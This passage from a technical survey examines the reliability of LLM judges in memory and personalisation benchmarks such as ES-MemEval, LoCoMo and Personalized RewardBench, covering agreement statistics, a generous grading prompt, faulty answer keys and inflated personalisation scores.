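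Scores for individual conversations would help show whether the judge rated the three criteria separately. Mistral-24B with retrieval lost the same small number of points on each scale. If the same conversations lost points on all three, the judge probably based its three scores on one overall impression. If different conversations lost points for memory and for empathy, the judge was separating the criteria even near the top of the scale. GPT-4o's own conversations can't be used for this check because none of them lost a point.

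### The human check and the defence of a low kappa

Chen and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators, who scored 50 answers, 40 summaries and 30 dialogues sampled from Mistral-24B with full history and Mistral-24B with retrieval. The judge agreed well with the annotators on answers and summaries, with weighted kappas between 0.60 and 0.78, but the results on dialogues were mixed.

| Agreement on dialogues | Full history | Retrieval |
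|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Exact agreement | 70% | 86.7% |

The judge is close to useless for the retrieval version by kappa and rank correlation, but its exact agreement and mean absolute difference are better there than anywhere else. Chen and colleagues attribute the low values to the human ratings, which were heavily skewed towards the maximum, and argue that exact agreement and mean absolute difference describe the judge more fairly.

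The explanation is plausible in principle, and a small example shows how large the effect can be. An exact agreement of 86.7% is 26 out of 30 dialogues. Suppose the judge and the human use only the scores 4 and 5 and disagree on four dialogues, with the judge giving the higher score in two and the human in the other two.

| Number of dialogues | Scores split evenly | Nearly all 5s |
|---|---|---|
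| Both give 5 | 13 | 25 |
| Both give 4 | 13 | 1 |
| Judge 5, human 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Judge 4, human 5 | 2 | 2 |

In the even case, each rater gives 5 to half of the dialogues, so they would agree half the time by luck:

$$P_e = 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.50 \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.867 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} \approx 0.73$$

In the skewed case, each gives 5 to 27 of the 30, and luck alone would produce agreement on 82%:

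$$P_e = 0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82 \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.867 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.26$$

Kappa drops from 0.73 to 0.26 even though the raters disagree equally often in both cases. Weighted kappa gives the same values here because only two neighbouring scores occur. The skewed case is realistic, because Mistral-24B with retrieval averaged 4.90, which implies about 27 top scores in 30. So a skew like the one Chen and colleagues describe is enough to explain most of the fall to 0.19.

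The two annotators in *From Judgments to Issues* had a negative kappa on a rating scale where the scores were bunched together, but reached 0.91 when they counted reasons for citations, where the values were well spread. Carelessness is therefore an unlikely explanation for the negative kappa.

The defence is right that a kappa of 0.19 doesn't prove the judge is bad. But Chen and colleagues also claim that the judge captures meaningful distinctions in these dialogues. Exact agreement can't support that claim because, as Norman and colleagues also point out, it isn't corrected for chance. In the skewed example, a judge that gave every dialogue a 5 would match the human on 27 out of 30, one more than the real judge.

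Switching to PABAK or Gwet's AC1, the measures used in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, avoids the collapse of kappa but doesn't solve this problem, because the judge that doesn't read still gets a higher score on both measures than the one that does. With two possible scores, PABAK sets chance agreement at one half whatever the raters do. AC1 sets it at $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of 5s, so chance agreement shrinks as the scores concentrate on one value.

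| Measure | Even split | Nearly all 5s | Judge that always gives 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 86.7% | 86.7% | 90% |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| PABAK | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Only kappa exposes a judge that gives every dialogue the same score. Kappa is harsh when scores are skewed, but a low value then means that the sample contains too few differences to show whether the judge can detect any. With only three imperfect dialogues out of 30, a couple of chance matches or mismatches decide the result. Adding worse conversations to the sample would fix this, and ES-MemEval already had them in its no-memory conversations, which had average scores from 1.42 to 3.79.

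Those would have been the most valuable to check, because they contain the invented memories. If people who knew the users' histories had given GPT-3.5-turbo a 1 for memory where the judge gave a 3, the judge's error would have been obvious. The published check also has only one kappa for each set-up and none for the separate scales, so it can't show whether the judge is better at rating memory than empathy, or whether people link the two as closely as the judge does.

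The defence gives too little weight to the full-history results, where the scores were more spread out and kappa reached 0.57, which is respectable for subjective ratings. But the judge and the humans disagreed on 30% of the scores, and those disagreements averaged 1.3 points. The average ratings of Mistral-24B's two set-ups differ by only about half a point, and the mean absolute difference can't show whether the judge was equally lenient towards both.

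*ENPMR-Bench* (2026), a later test of whether support chatbots bring up relevant memories unprompted, also uses GPT-4o as its judge. Two annotators independently scored a random sample of the replies, and the paper reports substantial agreement, measured by weighted kappa, between GPT-4o and each annotator. A random sample is a better basis for checking the judge than one hand-picked model, provided it includes weak replies as well as strong ones.

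The human annotators scored only Mistral-24B, so GPT-4o's perfect scores had no human check. Their ratings for Mistral-24B's retrieval version also clustered at the top, which suggests that people would have given GPT-4o high marks too, and that the easy rubric and the cooperative simulated user account for part of the ceiling. But people might not have given every conversation a 5 on every scale. If they had given GPT-4o a mixture of 4s and 5s, its two memory set-ups might have received different scores, and the human ratings would have shown how lenient GPT-4o is towards its own conversations.

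## Memory graded against an answer key: the LoCoMo benchmark and its audit

For questions of fact, researchers can give the judge a reference answer, so it can spot an invented memory without seeing the user's history. Developers of memory systems (software that saves past conversations and finds the relevant parts when a chatbot needs them) often test their systems this way. One of the benchmarks they cite most is LoCoMo, which Maharana and colleagues published in 2024.

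### Questions with a stored answer

LoCoMo consists of ten machine-written conversations, each between two people over about 27 sessions. Each conversation is short by current standards: *EverMemOS* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the length as about 9,000 tokens, and *Where to Look and What to Use* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives it as about 20,000. The benchmark has 1,986 questions, but the conversations don't contain answers to 446 of them, and evaluations commonly use only the other 1,540. Some of these ask for a single fact, some combine facts from several places, some require the system to work out a date, and 96 also need general knowledge.

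LongMemEval, the other common benchmark, has 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an AI assistant. Each history in the smaller version, LongMemEval-S, has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens. The questions also cover preferences and facts that change over time.

Word overlap is a poor measure here too. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about the number of doctor's appointments in March. The reference answer is "2", but their system named two doctors and scored 7.7 out of 100 for word overlap. *RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models and memory systems on 1,543 questions about long chats in Russian and in English translation. In English, Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest word-overlap score but the third-highest score from the judge. These evaluations therefore rely on a judge, which marks each answer right or wrong.

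### A prompt that asks for generosity

The grading prompt that many LoCoMo evaluations have copied comes from a 2025 paper by Chhikara and colleagues about their memory system, Mem0. Condensed, its instructions are:

> Compare the generated answer with the gold answer and label it CORRECT or WRONG. The generated answer may be much longer. Be generous: if it touches on the same topic as the gold answer, count it as CORRECT. For questions about time, accept any wording or format that refers to the same date or period.

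Some generosity in grading makes sense, since "7 May" and "May 7th" are the same date. But staying on topic is a much lower standard than answering correctly. One LoCoMo question, which *EvalMem* (2026) uses as a worked example, asks what Melanie's hand-painted bowl is a reminder of. The reference answer is "art and self-expression". The answer "It has a personal meaning for her" would be on topic but would mention neither art nor self-expression.

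Other researchers grade more strictly. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), whose paper is also called *Judging the Judges* but is unrelated to Soumik's, told their human graders to mark "December" wrong if the reference was "December 20". The graders were to accept extra information unless it was wrong. In Wang and colleagues' prompt, the judge only has to decide whether the response is correct or equivalent to the reference answer. A vague answer can therefore be marked right in one paper and wrong in another, even though both report "accuracy on LoCoMo".

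### The audit

Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) examined both the answer key and the judge. It found that 99 of the key's 1,540 reference answers (6.4%) were faulty. One names a "Ferrari 488 GTB", although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the picture's caption mentions only a red sports car. The car's name comes from a search phrase used to find stock photos, and memory systems never receive that phrase. Another reference answer gives a Sunday as the date of "last Saturday". In 24 questions, the key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker.

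The bowl question seems to contain the same kind of mistake. It asks about Melanie's bowl, but in the supporting line *EvalMem* cites, Caroline talks about "my hand-painted bowl". A memory system called MemBox answered that the meaning was not specified. The judge marked this wrong and *EvalMem* classed it as a retrieval failure, though the answer was arguably correct for a bowl belonging to Melanie.

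A system that answered every question correctly would be marked wrong on the 99 with faulty references and score about 93.6%. It could score higher if a lenient judge accepted "a red sports car" where the key has a Ferrari. Hu and colleagues report 93.05% for their own system, EverMemOS, about half a point below a perfect system's score. Either EverMemOS makes almost no mistakes, or the judge accepted some answers that don't match the key.

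Hu and colleagues also found that their system answered some questions correctly without retrieving any of the sessions marked as evidence. When it retrieved three passages per question, it missed all the marked sessions on 125 questions but still got 25 of them right. They attribute this to important facts recurring in several sessions, and give examples. A judge that accepts vague answers would also produce some results like these.

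To test the judge, Penfield Labs generated a deliberately wrong answer on the right topic for each of the 1,540 questions. It then graded these answers with GPT-4o-mini, using the judge settings and prompts of published evaluations. The judge accepted 62.81% of them. It rejected about 89% of answers with specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two thirds of the vague ones. Penfield Labs points out that weak memory systems fail like this when they find the right conversation but extract nothing specific from it.

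Penfield Labs mentions in a later post that it works on its own memory project, so it has an interest in showing that other systems' scores mean little. But it published all 99 errors and its scripts, so anyone can check the result. Hu and colleagues, who present contrary evidence, also have a conflict of interest because they work for the companies behind EverMemOS.

Penfield Labs questions what LongMemEval-S measures, because its histories fit into the context window of most current models, so a model can read everything and needs no memory system. A model that reads the full history can still miss the answer. With GPT-4o mini writing the answers, Wang and colleagues got 50.6% from the full history and 68.4% with their memory system. Newer models do better with long histories. On the English questions in RUMBA, GPT-5.4 reached 84% with the full history, while the best memory system reached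 70%. However, the memory systems all used GPT-4.1 mini to write their answers, and that model scored only 63% with the full history.

### What vague answers do to a score

Suppose that a system answers 60% of the questions correctly and gives a vague answer on the right topic to all the others. If the judge accepts every correct answer and 62.81% of the vague ones, the reported score is

$$0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.6281 \approx 0.85$$

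A system that answers 80% of questions correctly and the rest vaguely would score about 93%. Its 20-point gap from a perfect score would shrink to 7 points, which makes it much harder to see whether a new design is an improvement.

A less accurate system can also outscore a more accurate one. A system that is right 70% of the time and otherwise gives a specific wrong answer would score only about 73%, because the judge catches most of its errors. That is 12 points below the vague system that is right 60% of the time. A system that admits it doesn't know gets no credit for that on the 1,540 questions, all of which are supposed to have an answer. Developers who tune their systems to this score are therefore rewarded for vague answers, which don't help users who need specifics such as the time of an appointment.

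Real systems make both kinds of error. The next table keeps the judge's error rates fixed and changes only the share of wrong answers that are vague, again for a system that is right 60% of the time. The last two columns compare the judge with a person who grades every answer correctly.

| Wrong answers that are vague | Reported score | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 95.6% | 0.91 |
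| A quarter | 69.6% | 90.4% | 0.79 |
| Half | 74.8% | 85.2% | 0.67 |
| All | 85.1% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

The same judge can thus look excellent or mediocre depending on the answers it grades. The 85% is a worst case, and the audit doesn't establish how often real systems answer vaguely. But the conditions for vague answers are common. Across seven memory systems, *EvalMem* traced wrong answers to retrieval problems on 22.1% of all LoCoMo questions, to storage problems on 7.7%, and to problems writing the answer on 6.5%. In the bowl example, MemBox had retrieved ten passages, mostly on related topics, but not the one it needed. It then said that the meaning wasn't specified, but another system might have answered vaguely.

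### Why human checks still find high agreement

Hu and colleagues had five people grade each of 50 answers, 25 to LoCoMo questions and 25 to LongMemEval questions. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched 98.4% of their verdicts on LoCoMo, with a kappa of 0.89, and 99.2% on LongMemEval, with a kappa of 0.98. Hu and colleagues conclude that it is as reliable as a human at checking answers.

The published figures also imply roughly how many wrong answers the check contained. Agreement of 98.4% means that 123 of 125 individual verdicts matched. With a kappa of 0.891, chance agreement must have been about 0.85, which would result if the judge and the human raters each marked about 8% of the answers wrong, or about two of the 25. The same calculation for LongMemEval gives about six wrong answers.

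So the LoCoMo check tested the judge on about two wrong answers. The judge rejected both, but even a judge that accepts 78% of wrong answers would do that about one time in twenty. The check is good evidence that GPT-4o-mini accepts right answers, but very little evidence of how it treats vague ones.

*EvalMem* offers stronger evidence. Human annotators graded 120 answers drawn at random from the evaluations of seven systems on three benchmarks, and the judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with them on 96.7%, with a kappa of 0.91. By the same calculation, about 30 of these answers were wrong. The judge and the annotators disagreed on only four answers, so the judge accepted at most about 15% of the wrong ones. The table also gives a kappa of 0.91 for GPT-4o-mini when none of the wrong answers are vague.

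The simplest explanation for the difference from the audit is that Penfield Labs' sample contained only vague wrong answers, which are rare in ordinary samples. The newer judge and stricter grading rules may also contribute, since *EvalMem* accepts only answers that mean the same as the reference. Its four disagreements involved long answers that mixed the right value with outdated details, hedged guesses at unanswerable questions, and dates in an unfamiliar form.

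Wang and colleagues had two people grade all 500 of their system's LongMemEval-S answers, with a third to settle disagreements. The kappa of 0.92 they report measures agreement between the two people, not agreement with the judge. They also say the human evaluation was consistent with the judge's results, but they give no figure for that agreement.

Such checks can't uncover a faulty answer key either. The human graders in *EverMemOS* and *EvalMem* compared the system's answer with the reference answer without checking the conversation. If the reference was wrong, the human grader and the model judge would usually make the same mistake, which would count as agreement.

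In *LAZYMEM*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reviewed their own system's errors. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had marked about 100 of 314 LoCoMo answers wrong. Three experts set aside the judge's mistakes and the questions with faulty references, which left 60 errors. On LongMemEval, all 15 errors remained. At the rate Penfield Labs found, about 20 of the 314 LoCoMo questions would have faulty references, so the judge had probably also rejected a fair number of good answers. If all 40 discarded cases were correct, the system's accuracy was 81% instead of the reported 68%. The experts reviewed only rejected answers, so they couldn't find any that the judge had wrongly accepted.

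They traced 24 of the 60 errors to retrieval, 24 to reasoning by the model that wrote the answer, and 12 to the step that compresses old messages. Compression caused 13 of the 15 errors on LongMemEval. In questions that span several sessions, the small model that compresses messages often kept the right ones but left out details that the answer needed. A system that loses such details is especially likely to produce the vague answers that a generous judge marks correct.

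Questions about time need particular care because both the answer key and the judge can get them wrong. In RUMBA, models given the full history scored about 30 points lower when a time was only implied in the conversation than when it was stated. Most of that gap is probably because implied times are harder to work out, but some could come from judges failing to match two descriptions of the same date.

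### Replacing the judge

Wang and colleagues regraded the LongMemEval-S answers of seven systems with three newer judges. The scores are percentages of answers marked correct.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemLoc | 68.4 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| MemGAS | 60.2 | 60.8 | 60.0 | 58.2 |
| MemSkill | 59.1 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Memory-R1 | 45.6 | 41.2 | 41.8 | 41.2 |
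| MemoryAgent | 42.8 | 41.8 | 43.4 | 39.8 |
| Mem0 | 42.0 | 39.8 | 40.4 | 38.4 |
| MemoryTree | 41.4 | 42.6 | 43.2 | 40.4 |

MemLoc, Wang and colleagues' own system, leads by 8 to 10 points whichever judge grades it. The top three keep their order, but MemoryTree is last with GPT-4o and fourth with GPT-5. The standard error of a score near 42% on 500 questions is about 2.2 points, so the order of the bottom four is unreliable. MemGAS is one point ahead of MemSkill with GPT-4o and five points ahead with GPT-5. The judges aren't equally lenient towards every system, so a small lead can depend on which judge a team uses.

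*EvalMem* made a similar comparison on LoCoMo and found even less change. When GPT-4o replaced GPT-5-mini as the judge, none of the seven systems' scores changed by more than 0.6 points, and their ranking stayed the same. The score for MemoryOS, which tends to write longer answers, changed the most.

Neither comparison tests the weakness that Penfield Labs found. Wang and colleagues used a prompt that asks for a correct or equivalent answer, and both studies graded the ordinary output of memory systems. Penfield Labs recommends stronger judges, among other remedies, but a stronger model may follow the instruction to be generous more faithfully. Grading the 1,540 vague answers with an old and a new judge, each with the generous prompt and with a strict one, would show whether it does. If GPT-4o-mini rejects most of them under the strict prompt, the generous instructions are the main problem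 and are easy to fix.

Scores from different papers vary far more than these judge swaps would suggest. Hu and colleagues report 61.0% for Mem0 on LoCoMo, Yu and colleagues 45%, and Wang and colleagues 36.4%. The choice of judge can't explain all of this variation, because the papers also differ in the questions they include, and Yu and colleagues use a different model to write the answers. In RUMBA, Shevtsova and colleagues used POLLUX, a judge trained for Russian, on the Russian answers and DeepSeek-R1 on the English ones. They warn that part of the difference between languages may come from the judges.

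Small samples add to the uncertainty. Penfield estimates in *Proposal* that 56% of the comparisons between systems within a LoCoMo question category can't be distinguished from noise. For example, EverMemOS beats another system, Zep, by 76.04% to 75.00% on the 96 questions that need general knowledge, a difference of one question.

### What a reference answer fixes

Despite these faults, a judge with a reference answer spots errors much better than one without. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared the two on 500 pairs using balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of correct answers accepted and wrong answers rejected. The judge scored 0.645 with neither a reference answer nor the source information, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. It scored 0.852 with the source information and 0.919 with a reference answer alone. Part of the reference answer's advantage is mechanical,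 because a correct answer largely repeats it. With the reference answer alone, the judge wrongly flagged only 4.4% of correct answers. Given its balanced accuracy, this implies that it caught about 88% of the wrong ones, close to the 89% of specific errors caught in the LoCoMo audit.

A reference answer also gives the judge a reason to mark a response down. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that, without a reference, their ratings bunched near the top of the scale because most responses look good in isolation. This may partly explain why GPT-4o gave itself 5.00 for memory in conversation but much lower marks on questions with stored answers. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant self-preference when judges had reference answers, which is plausible if a reference leaves less room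 for the judges' own preferences.

But a reference answer doesn't specify how much of it a reply must contain, so a judge can be too strict or too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against official answers. It accepted only about 3% of the answers that people called wrong, but rejected 15% of those they called right, often because an answer was accurate but incomplete. GPT-4o got 62% from the judge and would have scored 72% with the human graders. The generous LoCoMo prompt can instead raise a system's score by accepting incomplete answers. A team therefore has to decide what counts as complete before grading starts, and test the judge on incomplete answers as well as wrong ones.

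For tasks with many good answers, a reference can make a judge worse. When *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* supplied a reference summary for judging 310 other summaries, the judge tended to flag more correct sentences as errors, though the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. The study concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and hurts when it gives one of many. A question about the date of a user's appointment has one right answer, but there are many good ways to reply when the user says she is dreading it.

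## Personalisation: judging whether a reply suits one particular person

Which reply is best depends partly on who the user is, since one person wants a plan for an appointment and another wants sympathy. Researchers who build personalised chatbots therefore often give the judge a description of the user and ask how well a reply suits that person. This question can mean at least three things, and a judge that answers one well may answer another poorly.

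### Mentioning, fitting and pleasing

Suppose that two chatbots have this invented profile of a user:

> Irene is a retired maths teacher who took up the cello last year. She likes short answers and dislikes flattery.

Irene asks what to do about a string that keeps going slack. One chatbot writes reply A:

> As a maths teacher and a new cellist, you'll love the reason, and what a clever question! Dry winter air shrinks the wooden peg, so it stops gripping. Push the peg in as you turn it.

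The other writes reply B:

> Push the peg in as you turn it. If it still slips, use peg paste.

A judge that checks whether a reply mentions the user's facts will score A higher, since A mentions two and B none. B scores higher if the judge checks for fit with the written profile, because it is short and doesn't flatter. But Irene might prefer A. Perhaps she wants short answers about train times but likes to understand how her instrument works, and would put up with the compliment to get the explanation. The profile doesn't cover this, so only Irene can say which reply suits her.

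Human raters who don't know Irene can count the facts in each reply and compare each reply with the profile, so a judge's agreement with them is good evidence that it can do both. But when they say which reply Irene would prefer, they are guessing from the same two sentences as the judge, and may agree with it only because they share a wrong idea of retired maths teachers. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, call a rating by the user first-person evaluation, and a rating by somebody working from a description third-person evaluation.

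Some judges give higher scores to replies that only appear personalised. *APM* (2026) gave the open model Qwen3.5-27B no information about the user but instructed it to write as if it knew the user well. This instruction raised its personalisation score from the judge, gpt-oss-120b, by 369%. The scale ended at 10, so the score without the instruction must have been about 2 or lower. The judge had no user profile either, so it couldn't detect that the familiarity was fake. The ES-MemEval judge seems to have accepted invented memories in a similar way.

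Judges also differ in how they treat real facts about the user. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, compared replies that openly mention such a fact ("Given your interest in machine learning...") with replies that don't. Several open-weight judges scored the open mentions higher. Mentions made little difference to the scores from human raters (0.03 points on a five-point scale) or GPT-5.4 (−0.07), but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 0.39 points lower. A team could therefore reverse its result by changing the judge. Across the five models tested, those that mentioned facts most often in their own replies also tended to favour mentions most when judging.

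### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the highest agreement figures for a judge of personalisation. It builds on LaMP-QA, a collection of questions that people asked about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with a personal rubric, a list of about five things the asker wanted the answer to cover, based on needs they had stated. One rubric, for a question about a problem at work, includes communication with the supervisor.

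Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write two replies to each of 2,830 questions, using a different prompt for each reply. They instructed it to satisfy the personal rubric in one, which they call the chosen reply, and to avoid what the rubric required in the other, which they call the rejected reply.

Five annotators divided the questions among themselves and scored both replies from 1 to 5 for factuality, relevance, helpfulness and fit with the personal rubric. They explained what was wrong with any unsatisfactory reply, and a final human checker oversaw its replacement. This affected 156 questions in a first round and 26 in a second. The annotators worked from the rubric and had not asked the questions themselves. Because they split the questions up, the study has no figure for agreement between annotators.

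The judge, the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored each reply with the personal rubric in its prompt. This table shows in how many pairs each reply scored higher.

| | Humans prefer the chosen reply | Humans score both the same |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers the chosen reply | 2,757 | 2 |
| Judge scores both the same | 61 | 1 |
| Judge prefers the rejected reply | 9 | 0 |

The judge and the humans agreed on 2,758 pairs, or 97.5%. But the humans preferred the chosen reply in all but three pairs, so agreeing with them mostly meant identifying the reply Gemini had written to satisfy the rubric. The judge was given that rubric, and the humans scored the two replies about 3.4 points apart on a five-point scale. A team comparing two versions of its own chatbot, both of which try to suit the user, has a much harder problem, as GPT-4 did when judging closely matched models in MT-Bench.

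The average scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, look much less alike than the preferences.

| | Chosen replies | Rejected replies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| Judge | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

The judge gave the chosen replies 0.86, compared with 0.97 from people, and the rejected ones 0.39, more than three times the human score of 0.12. Ma and colleagues describe it as slightly more conservative than people, but that is true only of the chosen replies. Over all replies it is 0.08 more lenient on average, because its lower scores for the chosen replies partly offset its higher scores for the rejected ones. If the judge shrinks differences equally along the whole scale, an improvement that people would score as 0.10 would appear as about 0.06. A preference count can't reveal this shrinkage, because the judge and people both score the chosen replies higher.

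The judge may have been generous because it gave partial credit for fluent, sensible text. It gave ordinary replies from a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, only 0.12 to 0.15 on average, far less than it gave Gemini's replies that deliberately missed the point. But the small model's replies may have satisfied even fewer of the criteria. Human scores for those replies would show whether they did.

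The benchmark is much harder when the judge gets neither the profile nor the rubric. Without them, Gemini 3 Flash, the best commercial model, picked the chosen reply in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject, compared with 67% to 74% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 65% to 71% for GPT-5.1. With both, Gemini reached 98% to 99%. A strong model can therefore easily check a reply against a list of someone's wishes, but has more difficulty working out what those wishes are. Adding the person's earlier questions to the prompt made the reward models (models that score replies for use in training) that Ma and colleagues tested perform worse. Using a separate model to first turn those questions into a likely rubric worked better.

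Even the 65% to 76% doesn't come entirely from understanding the user. Ma and colleagues attribute some of it to criteria that most people would share, such as politeness to a supervisor. The rejected replies were also somewhat worse in general, with average helpfulness scores of 4.30 to 4.55, against 4.89 to 4.97 for the right replies. A simple classifier trained on other pairs from the benchmark picked the right reply 61% to 65% of the time, using only how often each reply contained words like "the" and "of". Wording can't explain everything, because the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points when another model paraphrased all the replies.

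### A profile or a role as the point of comparison

In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) compared a judge, GPT-OSS-120B, with human raters on model replies, none of them deliberately written to fail. They took real users' requests for advice, creative ideas and leisure tips from URS Bench and combined them with profiles that a model had drawn from people's posts on the social network Bluesky. Two small models, Gemma3 4B and Qwen3 8B, produced the replies before and after fine-tuning. Nine computer science graduate students saw a query, a profile and two replies, and chose the reply that was "more personalized and useful". The judge agreed with the majority of the students in 90.14% of cases, with a kappa of 0.80.

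This is a more realistic test than Personalized RewardBench, and agreement is correspondingly lower. It may still have been fairly easy, because fine-tuning with the Bluesky profiles raised the judge's average score for Qwen3 8B from 5.59 to 7.27 out of 10. The sample also seems smaller than the 419 judgements reported. No whole number of cases out of 419 gives 90.14%, but 128 out of 142 does, which would fit about three votes per pair. With 142 pairs, the margin of error is about five points either way.

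The students could only check the replies against the profile, because the queries and profiles came from different people and nobody had both asked the question and matched the description. "More personalized and useful" also combines two criteria that can conflict. Li and colleagues describe how one of their models answered a query about hazardous incidents through the user's interest in *Barbie* and the anime series *Tamako Market*. A rater who counts references to the profile would call that reply more personalised, but it is hardly more useful.

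In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of persona, a role given to the chatbot, such as cardiologist or data scientist. Their results are useful here because the same judge and the same people scored several qualities separately. Three annotators and the judge, Qwen3.5-397B, answered yes-or-no checklist questions about replies to 100 tasks, and the share of items passed was converted to a score from 1 to 5. The ranges below cover the three annotators.

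| Quality | Kappa on checklist items | Spearman correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the perspective of the assigned role | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.87 to 0.91 |
| Has expert depth | 0.76 to 0.78 | 0.84 to 0.89 |
| Uses a fitting tone and genre | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.37 to 0.48 |
| Keeps its style across turns | 0.06 to 0.51 | 0.36 to 0.69 |

Ji and colleagues suggest that the role gives everyone something explicit to compare against, whereas a fitting tone is a matter of taste. The annotators also agreed poorly with one another on tone and style, which supports this explanation. A ceiling effect may also have lowered the correlations for tone, because seven of the eight chatbots averaged between 87 and 93 out of 100. Scores for taking the role's perspective varied more, from 47 to 80.

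Other work fits the idea that explicit criteria help. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) is about replies that force in irrelevant preferences, such as mentioning a user's love of a lively home when they ask for help with a moody cat. GPT-4.1 and two human annotators scored how severe this problem was in each reply, using guidelines that defined each type of error. Their scores agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.87.

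Agreement is much lower when human raters have to guess which option a user would prefer and the options weren't designed to differ clearly. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators compared 175 pairs of conversations and chose the system that the user would find more satisfying, or called a tie. Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini agreed with the annotators 59% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.34. Two annotators agreed with each other 47% of the time, with a kappa of 0.19. Some of the disagreement was about ties, which made up 22% of the human ratings but 0.6% of Gemma 4's verdicts and 7.4% of GPT-5-mini's. Without ties, the models agreed with the annotators 76% of the time.

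Here the judges agreed with the annotators more closely than the annotators agreed with each other. None of the annotators was the user, so this doesn't show that the judges' judgments matched what the user wanted.

### Thin profiles and stated confidence

In 2024, when many researchers used personalised judges without checking them, Dong and colleagues compared such judges with what users said about themselves. They gave a model a description of a person and two responses, and asked which one the person preferred. The correct answer came from the person's own ratings, survey answers or writing. The model also rated its certainty from 1 to 100, and verdicts rated 80 or higher counted as confident.

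Of the four datasets, PRISM contains ratings of chatbot replies by 1,500 people from 75 countries, OpinionQA contains answers to opinion surveys, and Empathic Conversations contains people's reactions to sad news stories. Personal Reddit tests whether a model can infer facts such as age or income from a post. These are GPT-4's results; guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset | Correct, all verdicts | Correct, confident verdicts | Share of verdicts that were confident |
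|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | 94.6% | 94.2% | 46% |
| PRISM | 72.8% | 90.8% | 12% |
| OpinionQA | 63.5% | 80.4% | 16% |
| Empathic Conversations | 59.1% | 100% (4 cases) | 1% |

GPT-4 averaged 72.5%, but Personal Reddit inflates that figure. Dong and colleagues point out that one of the responses in that dataset plainly matches the description, so the task resembles reading comprehension more than personalisation. On the other three datasets, GPT-4 averaged 65%. Dong and colleagues mainly blame profiles that contain too little information. For example, knowing that somebody is a doctor doesn't help much in predicting what they like to drink.

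GPT-4's verdicts were more often right when its stated confidence was high, but keeping only those verdicts meant discarding more than 80% of the cases in PRISM and OpinionQA. Stated confidence didn't help with GPT-3.5 on OpinionQA, where 57% of its confident verdicts were right, compared with 58% of the others.

Keeping only the confident verdicts can also leave a researcher with the cases in which personal taste matters least. When GPT-4 was given only a person's religion, its confident verdicts on OpinionQA fell from 480 to 10, as they should with so little information. On PRISM they fell only from 120 to 92, and 88% of those 92 were still right. Dong and colleagues explain that one of the two PRISM replies was often better whoever the user was.

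They also tested third-person raters by having three crowdworkers read the description in each of 300 OpinionQA cases and guess the person's answer. The crowdworkers' majority answer was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time. Among confident verdicts, GPT-4 was right in 38 of 48 cases and the crowdworkers in 30 of 42, but that is too few cases to show a real difference. A judge that always agreed with the crowdworkers' majority would still have been wrong about the person in more than a third of cases.

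### Newer models and real users

Much stronger models still have the problem. Zhang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write replies with and without relevant facts about real users. Three annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised replies no better than the generic ones. When the same five models acted as judges, all of them gave higher ratings than the annotators did. Their scores also correlated only weakly with the human ratings, at about 0.37 for the best judge. The annotators' scores correlated with one another at only 0.33, so differences in taste may explain much of the weak correlation. The inflated scores are a more serious problem, because they make personalisation look more successful than people found it.

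Model judges can also agree with one another and still be wrong, so checking one against another is not enough to validate them. In the same study, people and models decided which facts about a user should influence a reply. Each human annotator marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. The average kappa was 0.60 between two models and 0.43 between two people, but only 0.30 between a model and a person.

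*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) shows that human ratings are a less reliable benchmark when prompts are personalised. Human raters agreed with each other on 94% of comparisons for ordinary prompts, but on only 40% for prompts adapted to a particular user. Agreement between humans and model judges fell from 90% to 50%. The sample of personalised prompts was small, but a plausible explanation is that raters had to judge for a user whose preferences they might not share.

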